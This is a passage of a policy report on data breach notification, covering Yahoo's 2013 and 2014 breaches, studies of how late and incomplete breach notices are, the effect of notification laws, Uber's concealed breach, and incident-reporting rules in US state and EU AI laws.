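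Yahoo's security record makes it believable that the company failed to detect the breach for a long time. Even after receiving the stolen files, Yahoo could not identify the intrusion in which the thief had taken them. The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Frantz, said that from 2008 onwards Yahoo repeatedly failed to follow standard practice and to respond adequately to intrusions. She said several incidents before 2013 appeared to involve several million accounts. Yahoo denied that any breach had occurred before 2013.

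In Reuters' *Yahoo says all three billion accounts hacked in 2013 data theft* (2017), the security executive David Kennedy said that companies often have no system for collecting and storing all the network activity that investigators need to retrace a hacker's steps. Without such records, a company may find out about a theft only when the stolen data turn up elsewhere.

Stolen personal data often turn up because thieves sell them. A thief who takes a model's weights to run them privately has less reason to offer them to others, so an AI developer that missed the intrusion might wait even longer for outside evidence of it.

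A legal deadline for reporting would not have shortened the 39 months before Yahoo discovered the 2013 theft, because such deadlines start at discovery or later. But Yahoo's security team knew about the 2014 theft at the end of December 2014, so a deadline of 30 days from discovery would have required notice by 30 January 2015, about 600 days before Yahoo gave it.

### One billion accounts, then three billion

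In December 2016 Yahoo said the 2013 theft had affected "more than one billion" accounts. On 3 October 2017 it raised the figure to 3 billion, every account that existed at the time of the theft, as Hackett (2017) reported in *Yahoo Raises Breach Estimate to Full 3 Billion Accounts*. The correction came 293 days after the first announcement and about 50 months after the theft. The number of people affected was smaller, since many users had more than one account.

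Yahoo's first figure of more than one billion accounts was literally true, since the breach affected 3 billion, but it left the holders of some 2 billion accounts without notice. Yahoo's March 2017 annual report repeated the figure and said that the company had notified the affected users and that the investigation had concluded.

Verizon completed its purchase in June 2017, and its work to integrate Yahoo's systems led to the correction. Help Net Security's *The 2013 Yahoo breach affected all 3 billion of its users* quotes the company's explanation that it had "recently obtained new intelligence" and then investigated with outside experts. Reuters noted that Yahoo, Verizon, security firms and law enforcement had examined the breach for months without establishing its full scope.

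The plaintiffs alleged that by the end of January 2017 Yahoo had been alerted to the information that eventually revealed the true number of affected accounts. If they are right, the company took about eight months to follow it up and published the old figure in its annual report in the meantime. Even so, it may be that no one at Yahoo understood in January what the information meant.

A company can understate a breach because it is hiding something, because it stops investigating too early, or because its records don't allow a better count. The available evidence on Yahoo's first figure fits the last two explanations better than concealment. By then Yahoo had already announced the largest breach known at the time, so it had less to gain from hiding a higher number, though Verizon had not yet agreed to the final price.

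### Whether state law required notice

California's breach notification law did not cover online logins at the time of the first theft. An amendment signed on 27 September 2013 extended the law to cover a username or email address combined with a password, or a security question and answer, that would permit access to an online account. It took effect on 1 January 2014, about four months after the first theft and eleven months before the second.

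The passwords in both thefts were hashed. Hashing uses a mathematical function that can't be run in reverse to turn a password into a string of characters. When a user logs in, the website hashes the typed password and checks whether the result matches the stored string. A thief can't log in with the stored strings, but can hash millions of likely passwords and look for matches.

How well hashing protects a password depends on the method. In 2013 Yahoo used MD5, which computers can calculate very quickly and which the plaintiffs said the security industry already regarded as broken. Bcrypt protected most of the passwords stolen in 2014. It repeats the calculation many times to slow a thief down, and it adds random characters, called a salt, to each password so that two users with the same password have different stored strings.

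Some of the security questions and answers stolen from Yahoo were unencrypted, and an email address with a usable security answer meets the law's definition even without a password. Yahoo would therefore have had difficulty relying only on the argument that a well-hashed password doesn't "permit access" to anything and so doesn't trigger the law.

Yahoo did not contest that the 2014 theft involved personal information, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2017). The court declined to dismiss the claim that Yahoo had delayed notice of that theft. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. The claim later became part of a settlement.

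California had no deadline in days at the time, but given the committee's findings, a 21-month delay would have been hard to defend. Yahoo's best argument might have been that the people responsible for notices did not know about the copying. But the security team knew, and a company normally can't avoid a duty by failing to pass information between departments.

Yahoo did contest the claim over the forged cookies. It argued that the cookies let intruders into accounts without a password, so the intruders had not acquired a username and password together. The court allowed this claim to proceed too. The amendment's wording gave Yahoo an argument for not disclosing the intrusion, even though the intruders could read people's email.

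The court reached a different result on the 2013 theft. Yahoo argued that it owed no notice because the law did not cover logins in August 2013. The court disagreed, reasoning that a company breaks the law when it unreasonably delays notice after discovering a breach, so the version in force after discovery applies. If Yahoo discovered the theft in November 2016, the amended law applied. But the complaint gave no discovery date, so the court could not tell whether Yahoo had delayed.

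The plaintiffs tried again, arguing that Yahoo had failed to fix critical problems identified in outside security assessments from 2012 to 2016. In its second ruling, also titled *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2018), the court said this might show when Yahoo should have discovered the theft, but not when it did. It therefore dismissed the claim permanently and, for the same reason, found that it could not judge the delay in correcting the number of accounts.

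Yahoo's case is an example of the problem Skinner complained about in 2003. Because Yahoo had not noticed the largest theft, it had a defence to the charge of reporting it late. California separately requires companies to maintain reasonable security, which might have made Yahoo liable anyway, but the court dismissed that claim for the 2013 and 2014 thefts because the security provision did not cover online logins until 2016, two years after the notice provision did.

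The court also held that only California residents could sue under California's notification law, even though Yahoo had its headquarters there. That left two of the named plaintiffs with a claim for late notice. The others proposed to sue under the laws of more than a dozen other states, but the court required them to make a separate request with the details.

### Who made Yahoo pay

| Imposed or obtained by | Consequence | Date |
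|---|---|---|
| Verizon | $350 million off the purchase price | February 2017 |
| Yahoo's board | No 2016 cash bonus for the chief executive, Marissa Mayer | March 2017 |
| SEC | $35 million penalty | April 2018 |
| Investors | $80 million settlement of a securities class action | Final approval, September 2018 |
| Shareholders suing on the company's behalf | $29 million settlement | Final approval, January 2019 |
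| Users | $50 million settlement fund, rejected by the court; revised settlement later | Rejected January 2019; preliminary approval of the revision, July 2019 |

Mayer also offered to forgo an equity award for 2017, and the board accepted. The general counsel, Ronald Bell, resigned on the day Yahoo published the committee's findings and received no payment in connection with leaving.

The largest sum came from a private buyer, Verizon, which cut about $350 million, or 7.25%, from the roughly $4.83 billion it had agreed to pay. According to the users' lawsuit, Verizon had first demanded a $925 million reduction. The two companies also agreed to share some of the later costs of the breaches equally. The reduction reflected the thefts themselves as well as the late disclosures. Verizon would probably have wanted a discount on a business whose users' data had been stolen even if Yahoo had announced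 each theft within a week.

The stock market's reaction is also hard to attribute to the delay. Yahoo's shares fell 3% after the September announcement and 6% after the one in December, according to Willkie. The larger fall followed the disclosure of the 2013 theft, which Yahoo said it had known about for only a few weeks, whereas it had kept the theft announced in September quiet for 21 months. Investors may have been reacting to the number of accounts affected, or to the prospect that Verizon would withdraw.

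The SEC's penalty was more directly for delay. Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement* describes the case as the first SEC enforcement action against a public company over disclosure of a breach. The $35 million penalty was 70 times the $500,000 maximum that Florida's notification law now sets for late notice. However, the SEC acted for investors, whom Yahoo's reports had misled, not for the people whose data the hackers took. Its order did not address the 2013 theft, and as of April 2018 the SEC had charged no individuals.

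Users waited longest for a settlement. Judge Lucy Koh of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the first proposal in January 2019, partly because it did not properly disclose the size of the fund, the number of people covered or the claims they would give up. She called Yahoo's "history of nondisclosure and lack of transparency" egregious and wrote that it continued in the settlement papers. Willkie's *Court grants preliminary approval for Yahoo! data breach settlement* (2019) reports that a revised version received preliminary approval on 20 July 2019.

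Koh contrasted Yahoo with Anthem, a health insurer whose $115 million settlement covered about 79 million people. Anthem had notified people in time and given them two years of free credit monitoring before any settlement. Yahoo had offered no credit monitoring, and its users had not known they needed to protect themselves.

No penalty from a state attorney general appears among these consequences. In March 2017, two state attorneys general, the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and federal prosecutors in New York were seeking information from Yahoo. Koh's January 2019 ruling lists settlements with the SEC, investors and shareholders but none with a state. The list may be incomplete, and a state could have acted later. However, Davis Polk wrote in 2018 that state attorneys general had been obtaining significant penalties from other companies for late notice.

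## How late and how incomplete breach notices are

Most companies that disclose a breach do so much sooner than Yahoo did. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (Xu and Nguyen, 2022) studied 2,123 notices that companies filed with the California Attorney General between January 2012 and December 2020. Among notices that gave the necessary dates, the median reporting delay was 44 days, and a quarter of companies took 76 days or more.

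The median detection delay was shorter, at 20 days, but detection delays varied far more. In about 18% of the notices, the company had discovered the breach on the day it happened. In June 2019, the insurer Dominion National reported a breach that had begun 3,222 days earlier, in 2010, and that it had discovered only 82 days before reporting it. Cases like this raise the mean detection delay to 102 days, five times the median. The mean reporting delay, 62 days, is much closer to its median.

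The longest reporting delay was 539 days. UC San Diego Health took that long to report that everyone working at a San Diego charity had access to sensitive material about participants in an HIV study, a breach that did not involve a hacker.

### Detection varies more than reporting

Bisogni (2016), in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, read 445 letters that organisations sent to affected people in 2014. They came from the attorney general websites of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont. From discovery to letter, the median was 32.5 days and the mean 38. Bisogni also compared types of breach:

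| Type of breach | Mean detection delay | Mean reporting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking or malware | 158 days | 39 days |
| Misuse by an insider | 250 days | 45 days |
| Lost or stolen devices and papers | 18 days | 39 days |
| Accidental disclosure | 78 days | 33 days |

Organisations took about 14 times as long to detect misuse by an insider as to notice a missing laptop or file, though the insider figure comes from only 12 letters. They took only slightly longer to report the misuse. Once an organisation knew about a breach, the cause made little difference to how long it took to write to people, so reporting delays are a better basis than detection delays for predictions about a new kind of incident.

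The newest figures come from the law firm BakerHostetler, whose *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 1,250 incidents that it handled in 2025. Detection took a median of 3 days and a mean of 29. Notification followed discovery by a median of 59 days and a mean of 62.

Three days is short partly because many attackers reveal themselves. About half of the network intrusions in BakerHostetler's data involved ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. State-backed intruders want to stay hidden, and the firm says they often go unnoticed for more than a year.

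Across these three sources, the mean reporting delay ranges from 38 to 62 days, while the mean detection delay ranges from 29 to 113 days. Xu and Nguyen also cite IBM's widely quoted estimate of the mean detection delay, which was 212 days in 2021.

Some published averages leave out the time taken to report a breach. The Washington State Attorney General's Office tracks the "life cycle" of a breach, which is the time to discover it plus the time to contain it and restore the system. According to the *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report*, quoted by the news site DataBreaches.net, the average life cycle rose from 139 days in 2018 to 277 in 2019, largely because organisations took longer to discover breaches. The increase doesn't show that they took twice as long to notify anyone, because a company can contain a breach quickly and still report it late.

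### Whether companies are getting slower

*On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) analysed notices to the attorneys general of eight states, including California, Maine and Washington, about breaches that occurred between 2012 and 2021. The average share of breaches that companies reported in the quarter they occurred fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. At the start of the period, companies took two quarters to report 65% of breaches affecting more than 500 Californians. By the end, they took three.

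These figures measure the time from the breach to the report, so slower detection, slower reporting or both could explain the change. Of the eight states, only Maine published discovery dates, and only for three years.

BakerHostetler's annual medians suggest that notices have become later because reporting has slowed, not detection. Its clients' median detection delay fell from 12 or 13 days in 2019–2021 to 2 or 3 days in 2022–2025. The median time from discovery to notification rose from 33 days in 2018 to 66 in 2020, and has stayed between 59 and 67 since. The firm's mix of clients may have changed, but the California notices show a similar pattern. The median time from breach to notice in California rose from 55 days in 2012 to 146 in 2020, while detection delays showed no clear trend after the first few years.

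The technical investigation accounts for only part of the wait. BakerHostetler's median for completing one was 23 days in 2025, compared with 59 days to notification. Companies also have to work out whom to notify, and DataBreaches.net notes that an organisation may need months to establish whose personal information was in one employee's email account.

Another explanation is that companies treat the legal deadline as a target. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) says that US companies on average took the maximum time the law allowed before notifying people. BakerHostetler's 59 days fits this explanation, since federal health privacy rules allow 60 days and health care had more incidents than any other industry in the firm's data. Bisogni's results fit less well, because in 2014 the few states with a deadline mostly allowed 45 days, but the median letter went out after 32.5.

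### Notices that leave out the cause

Public breach notices have become much less informative. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 70% of notices in 2025 gave no information about the attack, up from 65% in 2024 and 45% in 2023. In 2020 nearly every organisation explained how its breach happened. The share of notices with no information about the attack reached 76% in the first half of 2026, according to the centre's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026).

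Some companies omit the cause because they don't know it. BakerHostetler lists the root cause as unknown in 19% of all its incidents and 34% of network intrusions. Both shares are far below 70%, so not knowing the cause probably explains only a minority of the omissions. The Identity Theft Resource Center urges businesses to put transparency ahead of limiting their liability, which implies that fear of lawsuits is another reason.

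Companies seem to tell regulators more. In the year to July 2024, Washington's attorney general received notices of 217 breaches caused by cyberattacks, and only six didn't give enough detail to identify the method, according to the office's *2024 Data Breach Report*. The two counts cover different breaches and classify them differently, but the gap is very large. One likely reason is that Washington has had a standard online form since 2021, while a company writing its own letter can leave the cause out. The office credits the form with making notices more accurate and complete.

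The Washington office warns that even notices to regulators are often incomplete and that companies may update them months later. It had to raise its count of notices sent to residents in 2023 by 11%, from 4.06 million to 4.52 million. The office also wants to cut the state's deadline for notifying residents from 30 days to three, which would mean that companies warn people sooner but know less about the breach when they do.

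Of the 445 letters Bisogni studied, 173 didn't say when the organisation discovered the breach, and 70 gave neither that date nor the date of the breach. Readers of those 70 letters could not tell how long ago their data was stolen.

Bisogni also classified the letters by how clearly they described the event and how they presented the risk. A letter from the credit reporting company Experian said that someone had accessed a client's consumer information "without proper authorization" but didn't explain how. Other letters were reassuring, such as one from Thomson Reuters telling customers it had "no reason to believe" that a contractor who had misused credit card information had misused theirs. The delivery company UPS, by contrast, told customers it felt it was "critical" to notify them.

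A notice that reports "no evidence of misuse" can be true and still mislead. The company may have found no evidence because it keeps few logs or has barely begun to investigate, and the recipient can't tell whether it searched thoroughly.

### Breaches that companies withheld or announced on busy days

Some companies don't disclose a cyber-attack until someone else discovers it. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light, but by 0.7% after a voluntary disclosure. The researchers concluded that companies under-report attacks.

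The difference would make sense if managers disclosed minor attacks and withheld serious ones. But investors may also have been punishing companies for withholding the news, and outsiders are probably more likely to discover a large attack than a small one. The comparison also leaves out withheld attacks that nobody discovered, so it can't show how common withholding is.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that withheld news of an attack. Managers were less likely to trade when state law clearly required them to report the attack. If managers traded because of an attack, they must have known about it, so slow detection can't explain all of these cases.

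In a 2013 survey by the security company ThreatTrack, which Bisogni cites, 57% of 200 security professionals at US companies said they had experienced a breach that they did not disclose. Some of those breaches may not have required notice.

Companies can also announce a breach on a day when other news is likely to overshadow it. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, examined US announcements from 2008 to 2018 and used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how busy the news was each day. Share prices fell less when a company announced a breach on a busy news day, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2022), where Foerderer works. The researchers recommend short deadlines because a company with more time has more days to choose from. Waiting for a busy news day may add little delay, but it can mean fewer people notice the announcement.

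These studies used data from before the SEC's 2023 rule on disclosing material incidents, so they can't show how much listed companies withhold now.

### Why measured delays are too short

A data set of breach notices contains only reported breaches, and Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten point out that an unknown number remain hidden. The longer a company takes to discover or report a breach, the more likely the breach is to be missing when a researcher collects the data, so the missing breaches are not a random sample.

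Suppose ten companies suffer a breach in the same month. Nine report it, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 14, 20 and 30 months, and the tenth never reports it.

| When a researcher collects the data | Breaches in the data | Median delay | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months after the breaches | 6 | 3.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 36 months after the breaches | 9 | 6 months | 9.9 months |
| If the researcher somehow knew of all ten | 10 | 7.5 months | Impossible to calculate |

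The companies behaved the same way in every row, but the median delay more than doubles as the slower cases come in. Some studies permanently leave out the slowest cases. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024), which estimates how many breaches have occurred but not yet come to light, excludes delays of more than a year.

Insurers have long had to account for late reports, because customers claim for some losses long after they happen. They estimate the number of losses "incurred but not reported" from how quickly earlier claims arrived. Avanzi and colleagues applied this method to data breaches. Breaches seemed to become less frequent after 2020 in the raw counts, but more frequent once the estimated late reports were added. The method can't estimate how many breaches companies will never report, because it relies on the timing of past reports.

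Bisogni and the California study selected notices by the date of the report, not the date of the breach. This reduces the bias toward short delays, because the notices sent in any one year include some about old breaches. But if breaches are becoming more common, recent ones with short delays will still make up too much of the sample. Breaches that nobody reports are also still missing.

Bisogni also excluded a few extreme cases from the averages, including six from the average reporting delay. This is common statistical practice and gives a better picture of the ordinary case, but it would almost certainly have excluded Yahoo.

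Breaches that companies have not discovered make detection delays look too short, and breaches that they know about but have not disclosed do the same for reporting delays. At the end of 2015, no list of notices included either of the two thefts from Yahoo, although Yahoo's security team had known about one of them for a year.

### Typical delays, extreme delays and Yahoo

The table compares Yahoo with the California notices of 2012 to 2020. The medians in a column don't add up, partly because some notices lack one of the dates. Yahoo's delays are counted up to its public announcements, leaving out its early warning to 26 users.

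| | Detection delay | Reporting delay | Breach to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, median | 20 days | 44 days | 102 days |
| California, slowest quarter | 96 days or more | 76 days or more | 223 days or more |
| California, longest | 3,140 days | 539 days | 3,222 days |
| BakerHostetler, 2025 median | 3 days | 59 days | Not given |
| Yahoo, 2013 theft | About 1,190 days | 2 to 6 weeks | About 1,220 days |
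| Yahoo, 2014 theft | Days | About 630 days | About 21 months |

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examined 214 breaches added to a public database in the second half of 2012. Half were added within 49 days of the breach, but a tenth took more than 570 days. The paper also gives the example of Uber, whose October 2016 breach of 57 million user records became public in November 2017.

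Yahoo took more than 12 times California's 75th-percentile detection time to detect the 2013 theft, but its reporting delay was ordinary if its account of the discovery is true. It detected the 2014 theft quickly, then took about 14 times the California median to announce it.

Yahoo's 630-day delay is also longer than the longest reporting delay in the California data, even though those data cover the period when Yahoo made its announcements. Anyone who took the discovery date from Yahoo's misleading first announcement of the 2014 theft would have recorded a short delay or none. Few companies that send a breach notice face as much scrutiny as Yahoo later did, so other long delays may appear in the data as short ones.

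## Whether notification laws and penalties change what companies do

Breach notification laws appear to have reduced identity theft slightly, but there is much less evidence that they make companies report breaches sooner. Because states passed their laws in different years, researchers have mostly compared states that had a law with states that did not. California's law took effect in 2003, and the last states passed theirs in 2018.

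Kesari illustrates the basic method by comparing identity theft reports per 100,000 people in Colorado, which adopted a notification law, and New Mexico, which had none at the time.

| | Colorado | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 92.5 | 83 |
| 2007 | 89 | 87.5 |
| Change | −3.5 | +4.5 |

If Colorado's reports had changed as New Mexico's did, they would have risen by 4.5 per 100,000 people. They fell by 3.5 instead, so the estimated effect of the law is 8 fewer reports per 100,000. This assumes that reports in the two states would have changed in the same way without the law. A fraud ring active in New Mexico in 2007 would make Colorado's law look more effective than it was.

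Using many states and years makes such accidents less important, but the comparison can still miss part of a law's effect. If Colorado's law leads a national retailer to improve its security, for example, the retailer's customers in New Mexico benefit too.

### Effects on identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues estimated that data breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%, based on reports that victims made to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The author version of the paper gives 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%, so the true effect could be quite small. When the researchers measured identity theft per 100,000 people instead of in percentage terms, the reduction was about 4% and the statistical evidence was weaker.

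Their main weakness is the data. Many victims never report identity theft, and a new law might prompt more of them to report it, which would hide some of the law's benefit. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting mentions of identity theft in local newspapers, and their result held. The victims' reports also covered every kind of identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet.

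Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones in this study. The researchers called a law strict if it required notice whenever someone acquired the data, covered both government and business, and let individuals sue. They did not test the effect of notification deadlines.

The effect may be small because many people do nothing when they receive a notice. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Romanosky and colleagues also cite a survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters.

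Kesari's study extends the data to 2020. For each state with a law, it constructs an artificial comparison state, a weighted average of states without the law whose earlier identity theft rates were similar. An earlier paper, Kesari (2022), in *Do data breach notification laws reduce medical identity theft?*, had looked at one type of identity theft, and at California's 2016 requirements in particular. The later study covers the whole country and estimates the effect of each provision separately:

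| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Any breach notification law | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Individuals' right to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice required for encrypted data if the thief has the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

Kesari suggests that regulators and credit agencies can do more with a notice than the average consumer can, but cannot identify the mechanism from the data. This is mildly encouraging for reports of stolen model weights, which would also go to a regulator. However, a regulator can do less about copied weights than about stolen Social Security numbers.

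The estimate for deadlines is among the least reliable in the table. Before the laws took effect, the artificial states matched the real ones less closely, on average, for this provision than for any other. Kesari also grouped all deadlines together, whether they allowed 45 days or 90. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, using data up to 2015 and a different statistical method, found that deadlines increased identity theft.

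### Effects on security and disclosure

Identity theft could fall because customers protect themselves or because companies improve their security. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches. But Romanosky and colleagues point out that the number of reported breaches is a poor measure of security, because the laws force companies to disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet. The count might therefore stay the same even if security improved.

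The software companies run is a more direct measure of how they responded. After California passed its notification law, companies headquartered there ran web server software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, a small improvement in security. The effect was clearest among large companies.

Lawmakers expected embarrassment to give companies a strong incentive to change, but its financial cost is often modest. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no loss of revenue at a retailer after a large breach. *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures*, which covers breaches from 2005 to 2014, found that share prices fell by only 0.27% on average when the news broke. Each extra piece of good news that a company released the same day could raise its return by 0.47%, enough to offset the average fall.

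Hospitals may be an exception. Kwon and Johnson, whose work Bisogni cites, found that breaches over a three-year period significantly reduced outpatient visits and admissions.

Foerderer and Schuetz found that companies benefit from announcing a breach on a busy news day. According to the press release *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022), such timing reduces the median loss of market value from $347 million to $85 million. The difference is more than 500 times the $500,000 that Florida can fine a company for late notice, so a company that considers only its share price would accept the fine in order to announce on a busier news day.

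Notification laws may also have made managers less open about other matters. *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws* (Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg, 2024) found that the risk of a crash in a company's share price rose after states introduced the laws. A crash can happen when managers hold back bad news for a long time and it then comes out all at once. The paper concluded that managers were holding back bad news because they feared investors would overreact to a compulsory breach disclosure. Share prices are only indirect evidence of this and don't show which news the managers withheld.

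The wording of a law seems to affect how many breaches companies disclose. In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) found fewer reported breaches in states that let companies withhold notice when they judge harm unlikely. Whether states publish notification letters also affects how many breaches become publicly known. Letters on four attorneys general's websites accounted for about 40% of the breaches in a national list for 2014, although only 14% of US companies were based in those states. Many breaches elsewhere probably led to letters that were never made public.

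### Whether a fixed deadline shortens the wait

None of these results shows whether a deadline in days makes companies report sooner. The most direct evidence comes from Radar, which sells software for handling breaches. *Are organizations compliant with data breach notification timeframes?* (2018) compared how long Radar's customers took to notify people in states with and without a deadline. Most took about the same time in both. About 11% were slower in states without a deadline, but 16% were faster.

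Deadlines may still have an effect. A company with customers in both Colorado, which has a 30-day deadline, and a state without one may well send all its letters together. Colorado's deadline would then speed up every letter, and a comparison between the two states would show no difference. Radar's figures also include no before-and-after comparison for a state that set a deadline.

Companies using Radar's software mostly met deadlines where they existed. According to IAPP's *Are organizations meeting their notification obligations when timelines are specified?*, 89% of notices in 2018 were on time, and most of the others were one or two weeks late. Only 1% were more than eight weeks late. Late notices tended to involve many people in several states, and regulators had allowed many of the delays. But companies that pay for software to track their deadlines are probably more punctual than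 most.

Bisogni and colleagues set out to model how the laws' provisions, including specific deadlines, affect notification times. They had little variation to work with, because only seven states had a deadline and the letters they used to measure delays came from four states, of which only Vermont had one in 2014.

Eight states set or changed their deadlines in 2018, yet the median reporting delay among BakerHostetler's clients doubled between 2018 and 2020. Much else changed in those years, including the start of the pandemic, so the deadlines may have prevented an even larger increase. They may also have slowed some companies down. If companies treat the legal maximum as a target, as *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* suggests, a company that could finish in 30 days may take longer under a 60-day limit.

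New York's notification deadline, which took effect in December 2024, and California's, which took effect in January 2026, make a better test possible. Researchers could compare the time from discovery to notice before and after each change, using organisations whose customers nearly all live in one state. Romanosky and colleagues note that breaches at hospitals, community colleges and state agencies usually affect residents of a single state, so other states' deadlines would seldom apply. The main obstacle is that California's public list of breaches doesn't give discovery dates.

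Such a test would help lawmakers choose a deadline for AI incidents more than another estimate of identity theft would. They currently can't tell from the breach record how much sooner a company would report under a 15-day deadline than under a duty to report "without unreasonable delay".

### Uber's payment to its hackers

Uber, the ride-hailing company, actively concealed a breach. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* records that hackers took data on 57 million people in October 2016 and that the public learned of it in November 2017. In between, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, but the company did not tell it about the new one.

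Uber disclosed the breach after a new chief executive took over. In 2018 it agreed to pay $148 million, about $2.60 for each person affected, to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The states had accused Uber of poor security as well as late notice, so the settlement was not only for the delay.

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Neither offence consists of missing a notification deadline, and prosecutors could charge him with obstruction only because the FTC was already investigating Uber.

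Yahoo's penalties also came mostly from outside the breach notification laws. Both companies faced the largest consequences for misleading those with power over them, which were a buyer and investors for Yahoo and a federal agency for Uber. An AI developer that conceals an incident may likewise face worse consequences for false statements to investors or officials than the fine for a late report.

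It is unclear whether the Uber case made other companies more honest. The median reporting delay at BakerHostetler's clients did not fall noticeably after the settlement or the conviction, but the median reflects ordinary delays and is poor evidence about cover-ups like Uber's. Security chiefs now have a personal reason to insist on disclosure, but they also have a reason to leave the decision to lawyers, which could delay disclosure.

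Bisogni cites an economic model by Laube and Böhme in which it is difficult to set penalties at a level that makes compulsory reporting beneficial to society. A company tempted to conceal a breach will consider its chance of being caught. If that chance is one in twenty, a $148 million penalty has an expected cost of $7.4 million. But a company that is already six months late is certain to reveal its lateness if it comes forward, so a larger penalty for lateness gives it a stronger reason to stay silent.

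Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than lateness and by making concealment easier to detect. Protecting employees who report hidden breaches would help with detection, as would requiring vendors to tell the regulator directly.

### The argument over short deadlines

One argument for short deadlines is that they can reduce victims' losses. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which people who detected identity theft within the first week lost 21% less money. A deadline set in days is also easier to enforce. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026) describes standards such as "without unreasonable delay" as vague and difficult to enforce, and Yahoo's users spent years arguing in court over what that phrase required.

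*Avoiding the Siren Call* (2025) argues that courts should judge delay by how the company investigated the breach, not by the number of days that passed. In several recent lawsuits, courts let claims of late notice proceed solely because earlier cases had treated a similar number of days as unreasonable on its face. The article's approach would be fairer to a company with a difficult investigation. But someone would have to examine the company's internal records in every disputed case, while counting days only requires knowing the date of discovery.

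Accuracy is a more serious concern. BakerHostetler's clients took a median of 23 days to complete a technical investigation, so a company with a three-day deadline would usually have to report before it knew what had happened. It might name the wrong cause, understate the number of victims or alarm people whose data was safe.

The EU's 72-hour rule lets companies file an incomplete first report and add details later. Staged reports suit regulators better than the public. A company can email a regulator an update at almost no cost, but sending a second letter to a million people is expensive and will leave some of them unsure which letter to believe.

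Short deadlines could also produce more unnecessary notices, because a company without time to rule out harm may notify everyone to be safe. Kesari finds that identity theft reports rose where companies had to disclose low-risk breaches, which is consistent with the worry that people who get too many notices stop reading them. The rise could also mean that more victims reported the crime, but Kesari finds little evidence for this. The objection about unnecessary notices also applies mainly to letters to individuals. A regulator can receive too many reports as well, but it can hire staff to sort them.

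Customers who sue a company over a breach can quote its early statements against it, including guesses that turn out to be wrong. The company's lawyers therefore have reason to tell investigators to write down as little as possible before the notification deadline. The company may then meet the deadline with a vague notice and learn less about its own breach.

Confidential reporting to a regulator answers part of this objection, if the law keeps the reports out of later lawsuits. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 calls for companies that run critical infrastructure to report incidents to federal regulators within 72 hours. Kesari describes it as mainly a national security law, in contrast to the states' consumer protection laws. Reporting the theft of model weights would serve a similar purpose.

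However, a company that can report in private avoids the embarrassment that was supposed to make it invest in security, and the public can't check whether the regulator acted on the report. A law could require publication after a fixed period, such as six months, by which time the company should have fixed the flaw. Regulators would get the early warning, and the company would still have to explain itself in public.

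## What AI incident laws require and how they may change

California's AI law requires a developer to report the theft of its model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. New York and Illinois will set the same condition from January 2027. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice calls for a report within five days, whether or not anyone is harmed.

The table compares California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), Illinois's SB 315, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act together with its Code of Practice.

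| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Theft of weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | As in California | As in California | Covered by the Code |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for weight theft under the Code |
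| Deadline runs from | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
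| Public information | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 | Code does not require publication of incident reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly sales |

### California's four kinds of incident

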